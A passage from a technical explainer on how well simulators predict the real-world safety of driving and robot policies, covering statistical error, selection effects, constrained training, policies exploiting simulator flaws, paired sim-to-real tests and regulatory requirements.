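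A simulator's crash rate can also match the real one because its errors offset each other. Suppose real drivers meet 300 dangerous cut-ins per million miles and crash in 1 of every 100, which gives 3 crashes. A simulator with only 100 cut-ins per million miles, whose drivers crash in 3 of every 100, also gives 3 crashes. But an automated car that crashes in 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins would have 0.3 crashes per million miles on the road and 0.1 in the simulator.

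### Sampling error and model error

None of these methods can detect such a mistake. The difference between an estimate and the real crash rate has two parts:

estimate − real rate = (estimate − simulator's rate) + (simulator's rate − real rate)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. The second is model error, which stays the same however many runs there are and however cleverly the developer chooses them. Since sampling error averages zero for an unbiased method, the typical size of the total is

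total error = √(sampling error² + model error²)

In the two-situation example, cut-ins made up 0.1% of runs and the simulator's rate was 11 crashes per million runs. If the traffic model has made cut-ins three times too rare, their real share is 0.3% and the real rate is 31 crashes per million. The table shows how the errors in plain Monte Carlo estimates change with more computation, in crashes per million runs.

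| Runs | Sampling error | Model error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 20 | 22.6 |
| 10 million | 1.05 | 20 | 20.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.105 | 20 | 20.00 |

Using ten thousand times as much computing reduces the total error by about an eighth. It also makes the result more misleading, because the 95% interval after a billion runs is 10.8 to 11.2, which excludes the real rate of 31. Importance sampling would reach the same wrong interval sooner, since a speed-up of 2,000 or 100,000 times only makes the sampling error shrink faster.

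Norden and colleagues write that "no search algorithm can inherently correct for a poor simulation environment". The published uncertainty in their openpilot test and in the Michigan assessment covers only sampling error. A developer could give a range that also reflects uncertainty about the traffic by repeating the calculation with different traffic assumptions. This takes little computation with importance sampling, because the frequency of cut-ins affects the estimate only through the weights. If new recordings showed that cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the developer could triple the weights of the 500 saved cut-in crashes, and the estimate would rise from 10 to 30 without any new runs.

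Reweighting can't correct a simulator that models the brakes, sensors or other drivers' reactions incorrectly in a way that changes which runs end in a crash. To find such errors, the developer has to run the same policy in a real car and compare the results with the simulator's.

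## What happens when policies are trained on the safety cost

A simulated safety cost can predict real-world risk well for policies not tuned to it, but may stop doing so once developers use it to choose or train policies. Choosing the policy with the lowest cost favours policies whose faults the simulator misses. Training has a stronger effect because it changes the policy in any way that lowers the cost, including ways that make it safer only in the simulator.

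### Selection on a noisy metric

Suppose a developer has five versions of a policy. Each version's simulated crash rate is its real crash rate plus an error, all in crashes per million miles.

| Version | Real rate | Simulator's error | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | +0.3 | 2.8 |
| C | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.4 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| E | 2.9 | +0.6 | 3.5 |

The simulator's errors average zero across the five versions, but the developer picks D, which has the lowest simulated rate and the highest real one.

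D is an unlucky case, and selection usually helps somewhat. If real rates and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_e, then on average

real improvement = simulated improvement × σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²)

Suppose the real rate averages 4 across versions of a policy, and the real rate and the simulator's error each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The version with the lowest simulated rate out of 100 will then have a simulated rate of about 2.2 and a real rate of about 3.1. With 10,000 versions, those rates fall to about 1.3 and 2.6. The larger search finds a safer policy, but the simulator understates that policy's real rate by more.

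A simulator fault can make a larger search select a worse policy than a smaller one. Suppose the simulator misses 2.5 crashes per million miles for one version in 1,000 because of how that version drives. A search of 100 versions will probably include no such version, but a search of 10,000 will include about ten and will almost certainly select one of them, with a real rate of about 3.5 crashes per million miles. More runs would not expose the fault, because it is the same in every run.

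### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) gave the first clear demonstration with robots. They trained nine navigation policies in Habitat, an indoor simulator, for 500 million steps each. The policies differed in their training settings and in their input, which was colour images, a depth sensor or depth estimated from images. The task was to stop within 20 centimetres of a given point.

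The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout into the simulator. Every policy then drove the same five routes three times per layout, both in simulation and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. That made 810 runs, and the half on the robot took about 40 hours. A failed run scored 0, and a successful one scored the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled.

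Under the settings of the AI Habitat Challenge 2019, a public contest, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.60 for this path score and only 0.18 for the success rate. Ranking by path score put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in a different order in simulation than in reality. The success correlation was low partly because all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates varied little.

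One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and Habitat measured the step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. A policy could therefore cut corners and get a better path score than the best legitimate route would. The real robot has a bump sensor and stops on contact.

Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.875 for the path score and 0.844 for success, and only five pairs changed order. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the researchers chose the settings by their correlation on the same nine policies, which is another case of selection on a noisy metric. Still, there was a good physical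 reason to turn sliding off, regardless of its effect on the correlation.

The published scores also allow a check on how much damage training with sliding did. The table averages the three sensor types.

| Training settings | Simulation with sliding | Simulation without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, no movement error | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| No sliding, half movement error | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
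| No sliding, full movement error | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Policies trained with sliding did no worse on the robot than the best of the others, although the paper describes such policies as failing "disastrously" in the real world. Allowing sliding in the test also inflated the scores of policies never trained with it. The clearest sign that policies learned to exploit sliding comes from scans of furnished buildings, which the researchers used only in simulation. There, turning sliding off lowered the scores of policies trained with it by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 and 0.23 for the other two groups, and left them with the lowest scores.

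*Out of the Box* (2021), a separate study with the same type of robot, also found that policies learned to slide along walls in Habitat and tended to get stuck when they tried this in real buildings. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) applied the correlation measure to robot arms and hands. The correlation was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real set-up. Those policies had learned from real demonstrations, so the result supports matching the simulator to reality but doesn't show whether policies exploit the simulator.

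### Lagrangian training

The Habitat policies trained on a navigation score. Lagrangian training uses the safety cost directly, to keep the average cost J_C below the limit d. The program turns the limit into a fine λ for each unit of cost and trains the policy to maximise J_R − λJ_C. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits power use rather than collisions, sets out the usual loop. The program runs the policy in many parallel simulations, improves it under the present fine, measures the average cost and then adjusts the fine:

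λ ← λ + η(J_C − d)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and the program keeps λ from going below a minimum, usually zero.

In an invented example, a robotaxi earns more by driving faster, and its income is 20√C if it accepts C collisions per million trips. With a fine of λ per collision, it keeps 20√C − λC, which is highest at C = (10/λ)². If the limit is 4 collisions and η is 0.1, a fine of 2 leads to 25 collisions, so the fine rises to 4.1 and collisions fall to about 6. A fine of 10 leads to 1 collision, so the fine falls to 9.7 and the car speeds up slightly. From either starting point, the fine eventually settles at 5 and collisions at the limit of 4.

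Training therefore makes a policy that starts below the limit more dangerous, as long as extra risk brings extra reward. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes this as correcting an "overly conservative" policy. Its update also responds to accumulated past violations and to how fast the cost is changing, which makes training more stable. The method in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) penalises only cost above the limit, so it too gives the policy no reason to be safer than the limit requires.

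A policy that is exactly at the simulated limit has no margin for simulator error. If the simulator misses half of all collisions, the robotaxi will have 8 collisions per million trips instead of the 4 allowed. Errors do more harm when the simulator misses some kinds of collision more often than others. Suppose it records every collision with pedestrians in plain view but only a quarter of those with hidden pedestrians. Suppose also that driving faster saves time in the same way past both kinds of pedestrian, with diminishing returns. Both policies below meet the simulated limit of 4.

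| Policy | Real collisions, plain view | Real collisions, hidden | Simulated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful with both | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Trained to earn the most within the limit | 0.8 | 12.8 | 4 | 13.6 |

The trained policy slows down for visible pedestrians, where each collision brings the full penalty, and speeds past places where pedestrians may be hidden. Based on the first policy, a developer would expect 1.6 real collisions for each simulated one, but the trained policy has 3.4. The simulator is the same in both rows, but training has shifted the risk to situations where the simulator records the smallest share of it.

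*SPiDR* (2025) requires that a policy trained only in simulation have an expected safety cost of at most d in the real environment. Meeting this limit in one simulator does not ensure that the policy will meet it there.

Physical tests have covered limits that robots break often. *PPO-EAL* (2026) trains policies in simulation with ceilings on how often a robot may exceed bounds on speed, position, torque and contact force, then runs a gear-assembly policy on a physical robot without further training. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), the policy first trains under cost limits in a simulator with varied settings, then keeps learning on the real robot. Researchers can check a ceiling on excess force within hours, because every run contains many chances to break it. Checking a ceiling of one crash per million miles would take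 a large fleet, so results from gear assembly are weak evidence that a car trained this way would respect such a limit.

### Image faults in comma.ai's simulator

A policy can learn to exploit a simulator even when its training includes no safety cost. comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, trains its steering policies to imitate human drivers, but lets them drive in simulation so that they learn to recover from their own errors. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) compares two simulators for this training. The first, a reprojective simulator, takes a recorded image, estimates how far away each point is, and redraws the scene as it would look from the simulated car's position.

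The redrawn images contain smears and lighting errors that grow as the car moves away from the recorded path. During training, the correct action is to steer back towards that path, which the human driver took. These faults indicate how far off the car is, so the policy learned to use them to predict the correct action. Images from a real road have no such faults, so a policy that depended on them would lose its cue to steer back.

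As a remedy, Goff and colleagues let the image-processing network pass only about 700 bits of information to the part that chooses the action. They imposed this limit by adding random noise to the network's output during training. The limit should favour information useful in every scene, such as the position of the lane, over fine details of the rendering. The paper doesn't compare policies with and without the limit, so it is unclear how much the limit helps.

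The second simulator is a world model, a network that generates the next video frame from the previous two seconds of video and the car's new position. It also receives frames from a few seconds later in the recording, from which it infers how to return the car to the human driver's path. Because it generates whole scenes, it avoids many of the faults of redrawn images. But when the researchers commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated video showed a somewhat smaller one.

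They then tested the policies in a third simulator, MetaDrive, which had played no part in training.

| Test | Imitation from recordings only | Trained in reprojective simulator | Trained in world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

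The policy with the smallest error on recordings failed most of the driving tests. Both simulator-trained policies drove well in a simulator they had not been trained in, which is good evidence that neither relied mainly on flaws in its training simulator.

Both policies also ran in customers' cars. According to the company's blog post, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, openpilot first used reprojective training in version 0.8.15 and the world model in version 0.10. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the first policy and 40,026 with the second. They had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with the first and 52% with the second. These figures show that customers found both policies usable. They can't show whether simulated success predicted safety, because they don't include counts of crashes or emergency takeovers, a human driver was supervising throughout,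 and a conventional program controlled the speed.

### Self-play driving

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the traffic and learn from one another. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in Apple's simulator Gigaflow. Training took under ten days on eight GPUs. The reward function rewards reaching waypoints and penalises collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. Each simulated driver gets its own random set of penalties, so some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic.

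In simulation, the trained policy travelled more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or exit from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco when the count includes more than police-reported crashes.

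The test conditions were much easier than those in training. The researchers set every driver, each a copy of the same policy, to put safety first. They also removed the random errors in vehicle movement and the random traffic-light timings, and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about 3. Each car perceived the others as 10 centimetres larger than they were.

The policy's results were weaker in other traffic. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. The researchers attributed all but five to the simulated traffic or an overlapping starting position. Those five amount to one avoidable collision in 20 hours, compared with one incident in about 153,000 hours of self-play. Some difference is expected, because the Waymax scenes include many merges and difficult turns, and errors in the recorded data contributed to some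 of the five collisions. But a factor of nearly 8,000 is a strong reason not to treat the self-play figure as a forecast.

No physical car was involved. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly instead of camera images, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors could supply this information. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that work on transferring such policies to real vehicles is needed before making claims about the physical world.

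In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach with smaller networks and a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to drive around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined in CARLA. Most of the rest arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

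Copies of the same policy can also avoid collisions by cooperating in ways that human drivers might not. In 63 test scenes, one car approached from a main road and another from a side road where it should have given way. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road yielded. A human driver with right of way would often keep going. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the broader concern that a policy trained to maximise its reward among copies of itself may be unable to coordinate safely with people. A collision count from self-play can't reveal this problem, because both cars follow the same learned convention.

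### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to test in simulators and scenarios that were not used in training. Sisask and colleagues found the oncoming-lane trick by running their policy in CARLA, and testing in MetaDrive revealed the weakness of comma.ai's imitation policy. This check misses errors that the simulators share. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who tries 100 versions in the second simulator and keeps the best is selecting on that simulator's errors too. At least one test should therefore stay unused until the final choice.

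Developers can also vary the simulator's settings at random during training, so that policies can't reliably exploit any single error. Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way, without giving the policy the values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently. In the Habitat study, doubling the random movement error during training raised the real path score for all three sensor types, by 0.13 on average, though there was only one policy per combination. Yet the simulator that best predicted real results had no random movement error, so the best settings for training a policy may be poor for evaluating it.

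Randomly varying a simulator's parameters protects only against errors within the range varied. The Tartu simulator varied tyre friction from 0.7 to 1.3, which allows braking at 6.9 metres per second squared or more. The wet road in the earlier crossing example is outside that range, because the car could brake at only 5 metres per second squared.

A third remedy is to test policies with a different cost from the one used in training. The stop-line penalty did not register a car using the oncoming lane, but CARLA's rule, which is defined differently, did. Gigaflow's results are more convincing for the same reason. Its policy beat specialised policies on three benchmarks with conflicting rules, including one that ignores red lights and one that penalises running them almost as heavily as hitting a car.

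A test score can easily influence training even when a policy is not trained on it directly. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the model with the best score on NAVSIM's second version, 54.7, learned from data that its developers had selected for high scores on that measure. The rival model's self-play teacher was not trained to score well on it. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence of better driving than it would be if both models had been trained without reference to the test.

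Some exposure to the test simulator can nevertheless improve prediction. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot-arm policies on nine tabletop tasks in simulation and reality. Light training on simulated demonstrations raised the average rank correlation between the two from 0.700 to 0.875, presumably because policies no longer failed just from the simulator looking unfamiliar. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at predicting which changes, such as new objects or layouts, would cause the most trouble on the real robot than it had been with no such training. The study tested only five policies, and they were trained to imitate demonstrations rather than minimise a cost. The researchers also needed the real-robot results to find the point at which more training began to distort the simulated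 ones.

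## Paired tests of the same policy in simulation and reality

A developer can measure the reality gap directly by running the same policy from the same starting conditions in simulation and in a real vehicle or robot. If the results differ, the cause must be the simulator, chance or a poor match between the starting conditions. The Habitat study of nine navigation policies used this paired design.

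Simulated and real results can agree on how situations compare without agreeing on how policies compare. In an invented example, policies A and B each drive through the same three junctions in simulation and in reality, and the developer records the smallest gap to another vehicle, in metres.

| Junction | A, simulated | A, real | B, simulated | B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
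| Average | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Quiet | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 9.5 |

The simulated and real gaps have a correlation of exactly 1 for each policy and 0.95 across all six pairs. Yet B has the larger average gap in simulation (7 metres, compared with 6 for A), while A has the larger one on the road (6.5 metres, compared with 5.5 for B). The correlation is high because the same junctions are busy in simulation and on the road. A developer choosing between A and B needs to know whether simulated and real results rank the policies in the same order, which a paired test of a single policy can't show.

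### Sim2Val and control variates

Agreement across situations is still useful, because it reduces the amount of real driving a developer needs to measure one policy. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study led by NVIDIA, did this with a standard statistical method called control variates:

estimate = F̄ − β(Ḡ_paired − Ḡ_extra)

F̄ is the real average over n paired drives, and Ḡ_paired is the simulated average over the same drives. Ḡ_extra is the simulated average over k further scenes that the policy drives only in simulation, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the paired drives happened to have more room than usual, Ḡ_paired will be larger than Ḡ_extra and the correction will lower the estimate. If the simulator always overstates the gap by a metre, the estimate doesn't change, because the error is in both simulated averages and cancels.

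With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − (k/(k + n)) × r²

where r is the correlation between the simulated and real results.

Luo and colleagues replayed scenes from one driving policy's real drives in a simulator that reconstructs them from the recordings. They used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulated scenes at intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 extra scenes on curvy roads. The correlation between real and simulated results exceeded 0.9 both for the distance to the nearest vehicle and for the distance from the lane centre. At intersections, the average nearest distance estimated from the real drives alone was 10.6 metres, with a standard error of 1.0. Adding the simulations changed the estimate to 9.6 metres and cut the standard error to 0.4, an 82.9% reduction in variance. Reaching the same precision with real driving alone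 would have required 807 drives. In the other three comparisons, the variance fell by 69.5% to 81.7%.

The benefit depends heavily on r. The table applies the formula with n = 138 and k = 781.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | Reduction in variance | Real drives needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.159 | 84.1% | 870 |
| 0.43 | 0.843 | 15.7% | 164 |
| 0.07 | 0.996 | 0.4% | 139 |

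The first correlation is the study's value for nearest distance at intersections. The second comes from a separate experiment on how often the time to collision fell below one second. That experiment compared open-loop with closed-loop simulation and involved no real driving by the policy. Extra simulation can't make up for a weak correlation, since even with unlimited simulated drives the factor for r = 0.43 falls only to 0.82.

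The correlation of 0.07 comes from a four-legged robot. The researchers commanded it to move at various velocities and measured its average error over two seconds, in 200 real runs and the matching simulations. Simulation reduced the variance by only 0.3%. The real error hardly varied between runs (the published variance implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 around an average of 0.48), so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the simulator predicted the wrong average error.

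Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to learn a mapping from the simulated error and the commanded velocity to the real error, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But those 50 runs could no longer be used in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%, the same as adding a dozen real runs. Luo and colleagues report that the same precision would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the runs used for the mapping.

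The study did not include crashes among its real-world metrics. If none of the 138 real drives ended in a crash, a crash metric would be zero for every drive, and its correlation with the simulated metric would be undefined. Knowing that the average gap is 10 metres is also little help in estimating how often the gap falls to zero, and the researchers acknowledge that their focus on averages may miss safety-critical behaviour. They also assume that the paired and extra scenes come from the same mix of driving. A company that mainly saves recordings of unusual events would violate that assumption, and its estimate could be biased.

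### Simulated failures repeated on a test track

Test tracks let researchers repeat simulated failures that would be too dangerous to stage on a public road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln that ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

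About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases and repeated them at a track in California, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

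Cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in 62.5% of their track runs, and cases that passed were safe in 93.3% of theirs. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the runs aren't fully independent: all eight in the first row repeat just two cases.

The one unsafe run among the passes was a near collision, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Two further runs of the same case were safe. In another case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. But even when the researchers reran the simulations with the timings measured on the track, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by much more than repeated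 simulations differed from one another.

These results are a good reason to investigate simulated failures, but weaker evidence that simulated passes are safe. About 26 of the 1,294 cases failed in simulation. If 62.5% of those were also unsafe on the track, one run of each would produce about 16 unsafe runs. The other 1,268 cases would produce just as many if one in 80 were unsafe. The five clean runs in the last row can't rule that out, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

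Fremont and colleagues also looked for the causes of the unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, its planner kept switching between yielding and going first. A simulator that supplied perfect positions for all road users could not have reproduced the detection failure, though it might have revealed the planner's switching.

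### Mean maximum rank violation

Researchers working with robot arms can compare many policies because an attempt at a tabletop task takes minutes at most and a failure usually does little damage. They often report mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). Unlike a rank correlation, MMRV accounts for how much worse the policy wrongly preferred in simulation performs in reality.

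If policies i and j have real success rates R_i and R_j, then

violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = average over i of the largest violation(i, j)

Suppose two simulators each rank the same three policies.

| Policy | Real success rate | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
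| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first simulator swaps B and C in the ranking, and their real success rates differ by 0.05. The largest violations for A, B and C are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so the MMRV is 0.033. The second swaps A and B, which differ by 0.30, so its MMRV is 0.20. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although a developer who trusted the second simulator would deploy B instead of A, a much better policy.

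MMRV is less suitable when harm is rare. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs and one that fails once in 100 have success rates only 0.009 apart. Ranking them in the wrong order in simulation therefore barely raises the MMRV, even though one fails ten times as often. For crash rates, a ratio would be more informative than a difference.

### Comparisons of robot policies

Li and colleagues used MMRV to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that imitate two common robot set-ups. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements. The whole study covered about 1,500 test runs. For six policies on three groups of tasks with one of the robots, the average Pearson correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the same policies by their error on recorded demonstrations gave an MMRV of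 0.375, so open-loop testing was again a poor guide. Three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning, which made them easier to rank.

SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also used its five policies and nine tasks to compare three simulators, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the instructions' wording or the objects, and checked whether each simulator still ranked the policies correctly.

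| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was also only 0.40. The later study suggests that a simulator validated for one robot and one set of policies needs to be validated again for others. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because it used a different robot and included newly built tasks.

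The real rankings in this comparison are uncertain. The researchers made five real runs per policy, task and type of change, so each real success rate is based on at most 45 runs. With 45 runs and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Some apparent simulator errors may therefore be due to chance in the real runs.

Two of the simulators also failed to show which changes would hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most on average, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this, but in VLA-Arena changes of layout had the largest effect, and the SIMPLER tests did not include unfamiliar objects. A developer who used VLA-Arena to decide where a robot needed more training might work on the wrong problem.

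Other studies from 2026 report closer agreement. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automatically builds a simulated scene from a single video of the real one. Over seven tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. The average correlation for PolaRiS, a rival system, was more than 0.59 lower. However, the comparison left out light training of the policies on PolaRiS's simulated data, a step that improves PolaRiS's predictions.

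The researchers tested five general-purpose policies on four of the tasks and three specially trained policies on the other three, so the correlation for each task is based on either five or three policies. If simulated and real results were unrelated, three policies would still produce a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven. High correlations on all seven tasks would be very unlikely by chance, but the correlation for any one task is weak evidence.

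In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) replaced the physics engine with a world model. For each real task, the model learned from about 600 recorded episodes, which one person could collect in six hours. They tested four types of policy at several stages of training on four tasks, using the same 20 starting positions per task in simulation and reality. Simulated and real scores rose together on every task, but on three of them the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones.

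A simulator that slightly overestimates a policy's success rate can greatly underestimate its failure rate. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality, the simulator predicts half as many failures as occur in reality. The starting positions also came from the range the world model was trained on, so simulation and reality may agree less in unfamiliar situations.

*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan et al., 2026) compared four methods that help robots learn from videos of people. Across 16 combinations of method and task, simulated and real success had a Pearson correlation of 0.894, a Spearman correlation of 0.851 and an MMRV of 0.06. The researchers trained one policy for the simulator and another for the real robot, so this was not a strict paired test. It tests whether a training method that works in simulation also works on a robot. Pooling the tasks probably raises the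 correlation. In simulation, the methods succeeded 57% to 82% of the time at putting a mug on a plate, but only 2% to 35% of the time at fitting a ring onto a peg. A simulator could get a high pooled correlation just by reproducing which task is harder, as in the junction example.

All these robot comparisons measure task success. If success only requires the mug to end up on the plate, a robot succeeds even if it knocks a glass onto the floor, and fails if it stops safely short of the plate. Wang, Syed and colleagues mention two other video-based simulators that researchers have used to assess both safety and performance, but such work is still uncommon. It is also uncommon in driving research, where at most 26 of 235 studies of the reality gap compared simulated collision rates with real ones.

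### The surrogate-endpoint test

Medical researchers have learned not to trust a proxy just because it correlates with the outcome. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

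A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that replaces the real outcome in a trial. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that it should meet:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here Z is the treatment, S is the surrogate and T is the true outcome. Once S is known, knowing which treatment a patient received must not change the prediction of T. S then accounts for the treatment's whole effect on T. For a driving policy, Z is the software version, S is the simulated safety score and T is whether the car crashes on the road.

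Suppose a car has one real crash for every 1,000 simulated near misses in every district of a city. Citywide, it has 2,000 simulated near misses and 2 real crashes per million miles. An update makes the car brake earlier and halves the simulated near misses, so the developer expects 1 crash per million miles. But half of the original crashes involved pedestrians whom the policy never detected. Earlier braking doesn't prevent those crashes, so the real rate falls only to 1.5.

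The correlation across districts was perfect, yet the developer who relied on it expected twice the real benefit. Prentice's condition fails because 1,000 near misses correspond to 1 crash with the old version and 1.5 crashes with the new one.

To check a simulator this way, a company would compare the simulated and real effects of many updates. Waymo would need to drive 530 million miles with each version to confirm a 20% cut in injury crashes, so testing ten successive updates (eleven versions) would take 5.8 billion miles.

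Li and colleagues could test effects of this kind much more cheaply with robot arms. When they put unfamiliar patterns on the table, success fell by an average of 25% in reality and 24% in simulation. Unfamiliar plain colours lowered it by 4% in reality and 2% in simulation. They also noticed in simulation that the policy Octo-Base was much more sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm than the policy RT-1-X. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive. This is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because they found the weakness in simulation before anyone had tested for it on the robot.

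### What regulators require

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation as evidence for approval has to show that the simulator is credible. According to *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024), UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to show that simulation results correlate with physical tests in the conditions where the system will be used.

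The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires the manufacturer to provide evidence on what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the system's operational design domain. The regulation sets no universal minimum correlation, and the manufacturer must justify its own measures and thresholds to the approval authority.

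Fei and colleagues, who work at Volvo Cars, show what such evidence can look like. They ran the same driving software in a simulator and on a test track in three scenarios: a stationary obstacle, a car that cut in, and a car that moved out of the lane to reveal an obstacle. The results cover 14 track runs. The researchers calculated a correlation over the successive moments of each run, and a relative error:

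relative error = √[Σ(m_i − g_i)² / Σm_i²]

where m_i is the measured value at moment i and g_i is the simulated one.

| Signal | Correlation, lowest to highest run | Relative error, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.99 in every run | 2% to 9% |
| Distance to the other vehicle or obstacle | 0.79 to 0.99 | 5% to 44% |
| Forward acceleration | 0.81 to 0.96 | 15% to 37% |

When a car brakes, its simulated and real speeds can easily have a high correlation over time even if the simulator gets the braking rate wrong. In the earlier crossing example, the simulated car braked at 7 metres per second squared and the real one at 5, both from 14 metres per second. Both speeds fall in a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1 until the simulated car stops. But the real car needs another 5.6 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The relative error would reveal the difference,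 so Fei and colleagues report it as well.

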